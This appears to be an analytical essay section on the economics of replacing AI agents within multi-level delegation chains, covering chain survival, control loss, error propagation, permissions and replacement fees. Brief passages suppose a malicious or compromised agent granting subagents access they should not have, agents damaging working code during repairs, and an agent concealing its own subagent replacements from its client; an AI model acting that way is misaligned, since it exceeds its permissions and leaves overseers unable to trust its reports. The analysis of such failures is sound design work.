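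Records for AI agents are harder to get right. Anthropic observes that agents currently have "no reputation to lose" and that an owner can copy or repurpose one at will. If a record were attached to one running copy, the owner could escape it by starting another. Attaching it to the owner prevents this, but the owner could earn a good record with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. The record would therefore have to identify both the owner and the model. It would also have to change slowly enough not to reward luck, unlike the reputations in AI-Work.

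A market for agents with different owners could combine certified owners, portable records and small first jobs for newcomers. Clients could then leave a bad partner without penalty, but starting again would still be expensive for a vendor that cheated.

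## How replacement at one level affects a whole delegation chain

When an agent leaves a partner that has subagents of its own, the change affects those subagents too. In a delegation chain, each agent passes part of its task to the next. Replacing an agent in the middle leaves the agents below it working for one that did not brief them and has never seen their work.

### How long a chain stays intact

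If a chain has n links and each breaks independently with probability s per period, the whole chain survives a period with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. With s = 0.1 and four links, this is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. The first break then comes after 1/(1 − 0.656), or about 2.9 periods on average, whereas a single link lasts ten on average. For the whole chain to last ten periods on average, the separation rate s of each link would have to be about 2.6 per cent.

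An outage or a faulty model release can break several links at once. If all four links always broke together, the chain would stay intact in 90 per cent of periods and lose all four links in the other 10 per cent.

The effect of replacing an agent depends on what happens to the agents below it. A dismissal rule ends every agent beneath the one replaced, while an inheritance rule passes its subagents to the successor. In the four-link chain, the dismissal rule cuts the bottom agent's expected tenure from ten periods to 2.9. The chain needs about 0.90 new agents per period, compared with 0.4 under inheritance. The difference is larger in teams that branch. If a middle agent has ten subagents, replacing it requires eleven new agents under the dismissal rule and one under inheritance.

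Under inheritance, the subagents keep their context, including any wrong instructions from the agent that left. The dismissal rule is therefore better when a middle agent has misled everyone below it.

### How one vacancy opens another

In human employment, a departure can also lead to hiring elsewhere. An employer that fills a post with someone who already has a job leaves another employer with a vacancy. If employers refill every post and fill a share φ of them with people who already have jobs, one departure leads to 1/(1 − φ) hires on average. This is two hires if φ is one-half and four if it is three-quarters.

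In *Jobs and Matches*, Schoefer and Mercan (2019) found that German employers classed 56 per cent of their vacancies as replacements for people who had left. In their model, a firm pays once to create a post, so the post is still worth filling after the worker leaves. Vacancy chains raise total employment only if the refilled posts do not crowd out an equal number of new ones. They reviewed 15 studies and concluded that this crowding out is limited in the short run. They calculated that if replacement hiring had held steady in the Great Recession, American job openings would have fallen by 20 per cent instead of 30.

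In the simple formula, the chain ends when an unemployed person takes a post. Robert Hall objected to an earlier theory of this kind, arguing that if unemployment is constant, someone else must have lost a job in the meantime, so the chain continues. Schoefer and Mercan's model avoids this objection by letting total employment change. The Philadelphia Fed's *Replacement Hiring Means Job Vacancies Beget More Vacancies* describes a related model in which rising recruitment costs eventually end the chain.

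Filling a post with a copy of a model, whether a fresh one or a copy of an experienced subagent, leaves no other post empty, so φ is zero and the chain ends with one hire. Vacancy chains therefore matter only where copying is limited, for example because the budget allows only ten agents at a time or because the job needs a human expert, who can do only one job at a time.

### Losing control across layers

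In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) argued that firms cannot grow without limit because the people at the top lose control as they add layers. He defined control as the fraction a of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If this fraction is the same at every level, a firm with n levels carries out

aⁿ⁻¹

of what the top manager intends. With a at 0.9, this is 81 per cent for three levels and 66 per cent for five.

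van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, explain that losses accumulate because nobody further down restores the part of an order that has been garbled. Williamson's evidence came from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which each person reproduced the previous person's version of a text or drawing. After 18 people had copied a drawing of an owl, it was recognisably a cat.

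A firm can remove a layer by giving each manager more subordinates, but the manager then has less time for each. A firm with 100 workers needs three levels if each manager has ten subordinates, and four if each has five. If a is 0.9 in the three-level firm, the four-level firm keeps more control only if closer supervision raises a above about 0.93.

*Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* reports, from questionnaires in 215 departments, that control over results passed through three levels with relatively little loss, but control over how people worked showed almost no consistency between levels.

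Software can avoid part of the loss because it can copy text exactly. If every agent receives the user's original request and the tests the work must pass, an agent at the bottom can check its own brief against them. Williamson's assumption that errors are never corrected then no longer holds, provided the agent objects when its brief conflicts with the request or the tests. Tomašev and colleagues warn that current agents comply with any request that does not trigger a safety rule, so a long chain can pass on a subtle mistake without any agent questioning it. They want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a human.

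Replacing a middle agent adds another chance to misunderstand the orchestrator's requirements. Suppose the original agent and its successor each interpret 90 per cent of the requirements correctly, with independent mistakes. If the subagents do half the work under each, both halves will follow the correct interpretation on only 81 per cent of the requirements.

### When one weak link spoils the rest

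Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his model after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A product requires n tasks, and a worker's quality q is the share of the product's value that survives the worker's task on average. If we leave out machinery, the expected value of the product is

V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where V is its value when everyone works perfectly. The model assumes that workers make mistakes independently and that a firm cannot replace one good worker with two mediocre ones.

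Suppose a finished service is worth $100 and four agents each have a quality of 0.95. The expected value is about $81. If one agent's quality drops to 0.60, the expected value falls to $51, although the other three work as well as before. Replacing the weak agent with another of 0.95 gains $30. If the other three each had a quality of only 0.70, the same replacement would gain $12. Kremer concludes that firms will match skilled workers with one another, because a good worker adds most where the others are good too.

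In a variant of the model, workers complete the tasks in order and discard a spoiled product before doing more work on it. A late mistake wastes more work than an early one, so the best workers should come last. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, who left the canvas and most of a figure to assistants but painted the face and hands himself. An owner that checks every stage has the same reason to put its best AI model at the end of a chain.

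Without such checks, an early mistake can corrupt every later stage. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) planted an error at the first stage of a chain of calculations by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Excluding tool faults, the error corrupted an average of 0.9 later stages when the chain had three stages and 4.7 when it had seven. Chen and colleagues note that this growth is partly built into the task, since each stage uses the previous result.

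Recovery depended heavily on the kind of error. When a tool failed, the model did the calculation itself and always reached the right answer. When the error was corrupted context, conflicting reports or a premature action, the model never recovered, and retrying reproduced the error. A fresh copy that receives the same bad input is likely to fail too, so replacing the agent that reports a failure may leave the cause in place.

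Kremer assumes that several less skilled workers cannot substitute for one skilled worker. This assumption is weaker for AI agents when extra copies cost little to run and a check can detect failures. If an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time and its failures are independent, two attempts give a 96 per cent chance of at least one success. The second attempt adds little if both copies fail for the same reason.

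*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a chain of AI steps in which a person checks only the last result and repeats the whole chain until it is right. If each of three steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, all three succeed 72.9 per cent of the time, so the chain needs 1.37 attempts on average, or 4.1 steps. Checking after every step reduces this to 3.3 steps but raises the number of checks from 1.37 to 3.3. The extra checks are worthwhile if a check costs less than about 40 per cent as much as a step. They also show which step failed, so the owner can replace one agent instead of the whole chain.

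### A false alarm in a three-level team

Suppose orchestrator A runs the codebase migration and gives the billing service to agent B. B has three subagents, which handle the dependencies, the code and the tests. Halfway through, A tests whether billing works with the other services, and the test fails.

The test fails 10 per cent of sound work, and B's team makes a real error in 5 per cent of cases. The chance that this failure reflects a real error is therefore 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10), or about 34 per cent. A replaces B immediately instead of rerunning the test, which would cost a few cents. A second failure would raise the chance to 84 per cent, assuming false failures are independent.

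#### Repeated work

B's successor costs $1.50 to start. Under the dismissal rule, A's team also has to start three new subagents at $0.70 each and redo $2.00 of work that existed only in the old subagents' contexts, for a total of $5.60. Under inheritance, the successor spends $0.10 reading each of the three subagents' reports, for a total of $1.80. In about two cases out of three, replacing B does not fix the problem.

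Traces of the old team's work can also mislead the new one. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) examines 147 incidents on a platform whose agents write and repair software. In one incident, a log outside the agents' workspace kept 21 events from six runs of the same task. A test that expected one event found three and failed, although the code was correct. No repair to the code could have made the test pass.

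#### Lost instructions

Suppose a user has told B that two customers still need the old invoice format, and B told its code subagent but not A. Under the dismissal rule, nobody left in the team knows that the format is still needed. Under inheritance, the code subagent knows, but B's successor may tell it to delete the format. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, a 2026 benchmark of office work, lists delegating with too little information as one of three common failures, along with delegating in the wrong order and not delegating at all.

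A may not know what went wrong either. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compares a single agent searching the web with an orchestrator that can see only its subagent's final answer. On questions where a website refused access, the single agent answered about 73 per cent correctly, compared with 52 to 54 per cent for the two delegated versions. The questions may not have been equally hard, since different agents visited different pages. Still, an orchestrator that has no record of the blocked page may send a replacement subagent back to it.

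Leaving out a diagnosis can also create a lot of extra work. On the platform Shaikh and colleagues studied, one repair took 943 turns over 71 minutes, with 451 of those turns spent reading or searching. The platform had already computed much of what the agents were looking for, but had discarded it.

#### Permissions to revoke and reissue

B had permission to change the billing code and use a test database. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should pass on only the part of its authority that each subtask needs, so B gave its test subagent access to the database but not the code. If the subagents' permissions depend on B's, revoking B's cancels theirs too. A therefore has to revoke four sets of permissions and issue four new ones, even if the subagents stay.

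The owner could attach the subagents' permissions to the billing job instead, so they remain valid when B leaves. This saves time in an ordinary replacement but is dangerous if B was malicious or compromised, because B may have given its subagents access they should not have. For such cases, Tomašev and colleagues want the system to cancel permissions along the whole chain. Under the dismissal rule, the system must do this at every replacement, because otherwise an old subagent could keep changing the database while its replacement works on it.

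The successor may also need approval before it grants permissions of its own. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent may be able to do a job but unable to judge whether others can be trusted with it, in which case it should consult an outside verifier. A contract can prepare for a replacement by naming a backup agent and setting its payment.

#### Responsibility for the result

In Tomašev and colleagues' framework, B answers to A for everything its subagents do. B checks their work and sends A a signed report, and A checks both B's own work and whether B checked the rest. If B is replaced halfway through, its successor takes over work it did not assign or check. The successor should test this work before accepting responsibility for it, or record which parts B is still responsible for.

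Tomašev and colleagues also suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the human for new authority. It would be sensible to put one wherever a middle agent is replaced. When the agents belong to different companies, the firebreak determines who pays for a mistake. Within one company, the owner pays either way, but a record of who assigned and checked each part still helps find the cause. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) proposes a formal method for dividing responsibility for an error among the agents in a chain.

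Blaming the wrong agent can create new errors. In another incident that Shaikh and colleagues describe, two components caused a failure, but the platform reopened five for repair, and three agents damaged working code. After the platform began tracing failures to the step where they occurred, it reopened only two components in the same case. The incidents come from one platform, and the team that runs it diagnosed them, so they show that such damage happens but not how often.

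### Which replacements a charge prevents

Charges and waiting periods could both discourage mistakes like A's, but they differ in which other replacements they prevent. Suppose B is still in place and considers five replacements among its subagents in one day. The table shows what B expects to gain from each and what the owner would actually gain, after the real cost of replacement but before any fee.

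The flat fee is $2. The rising fee starts at $1 and doubles after every replacement. The cooldown requires B to wait an hour between replacements. The delay at 9.20 reduces the gain from $5 to $4.

| Reason for replacement | Expected gain | Actual gain | Flat fee | Rising fee | Cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.00: dependency subagent fails an unreliable test | $1.50 | −$2.00 | Prevented | Allowed | Allowed |
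| 9.20: code subagent has misread the specification | $5.00 | $5.00 | Allowed | Allowed | Delayed |
| 9.40: test subagent fails the unreliable test | $1.50 | −$2.00 | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| 14.00: dependency subagent's context is nearly full | $1.50 | $1.50 | Prevented | Prevented | Allowed |
| 16.00: test subagent keeps repeating one action | $3.50 | $3.50 | Allowed | Prevented | Allowed |
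| Total actual gain | | | $8.50 | $3.00 | $7.00 |

With no charge, B makes all five replacements and the owner gains $6.00. The flat fee prevents both mistakes but also one useful replacement, because B expects the same small gain from all three. The rising fee is still too low to prevent the first mistake, and by the afternoon it is high enough to prevent two useful replacements. The cooldown prevents the second mistake only because the test has passed on another run by the time B may act.

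The ranking depends on how wrong B is. If B expected to gain $3 from replacing a subagent after a false alarm, the flat fee would prevent neither mistake and the total would fall to $4.50, while the cooldown would still yield $7.00. Rerunning the unreliable test before any replacement would do better than all three, with a gain of almost $10, because it would prevent both mistakes and allow every useful replacement.

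Shaikh and colleagues report that a badly designed limit can stop agents that are close to succeeding. Their platform stopped repairs that seemed to make no progress, but for one class of failures it judged progress by the name of the failing check, which stayed the same however many faults the agent had fixed. It therefore stopped every such repair in the third round. In one run, the number of working components fell from six to three, although one of the stopped agents only needed to add one missing entry to pass.

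The platform now limits repairs separately for each component and each kind of failure, because many different failures could otherwise use up one component's repairs, or one recurring failure could leave none for the others. Anyone designing a rising fee faces the same choice about what to count. The platform can also allow one more round with a stronger model before it gives up. A similar exception would be useful when a fee has become too high.

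### Moving replacements to another level

A fee for replacing agents at one level can increase replacement at another. Suppose the billing service has a real fault, and A does not know whether it lies with B or with B's subagents. A can replace B for $1.50 and keep the subagents, or tell B to replace all three subagents for $2.10. If both options seem equally likely to help, A replaces B. With a $1 fee for replacing agents at B's level, replacing B costs $2.50, so A has the subagents replaced instead. Any fee above $0.60 has this effect.

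Recorded replacements at B's level fall from one to zero, but the team as a whole replaces three agents instead of one. If B was at fault, the three new subagents receive the same bad instructions and the problem remains.

Charging for replacements only at the bottom of the chain can shift them to higher levels. If B has to pay $1 for each new subagent, it may report that the job has failed and leave the decision to A. Under the dismissal rule, A can then replace B and all three subagents without paying B's fee, so the team starts four agents when one new subagent might have been enough.

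If a designer charged the same $2 fee for every new agent at every level, the fees would add $8 to the cost of replacing B under the dismissal rule, compared with $2 under inheritance. A would then have a reason to keep B's subagents even when B had misled them. As with a single subagent, the fee should cover only what A overlooks, which here includes the subagents' lost work.

A also needs to know what happens below B. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent may not want to reveal its suppliers to its client. If B reports only finished work, A may see one stable subagent while B replaces its own subagents after every task.

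No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to track turnover at each level of a chain, so it is not known whether orchestrators would shift replacements between levels in this way. Chen and colleagues measure how far errors spread and how often agents recover. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) finds that teams are more likely than single agents to get stuck waiting on one another when many steps depend on earlier ones. Mieczkowski and colleagues found a median of 4 failed tests when tasks were assigned in advance and 19 when agents chose their own, but they left ways of coping with failed agents to future work. Shaikh and colleagues give the costs of individual incidents but no replacement rate.

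Researchers could fill this gap by running the same jobs with and without a fee at one level and counting new agents at every level. They would also have to record which agent made each replacement and whether the subagents below stayed.
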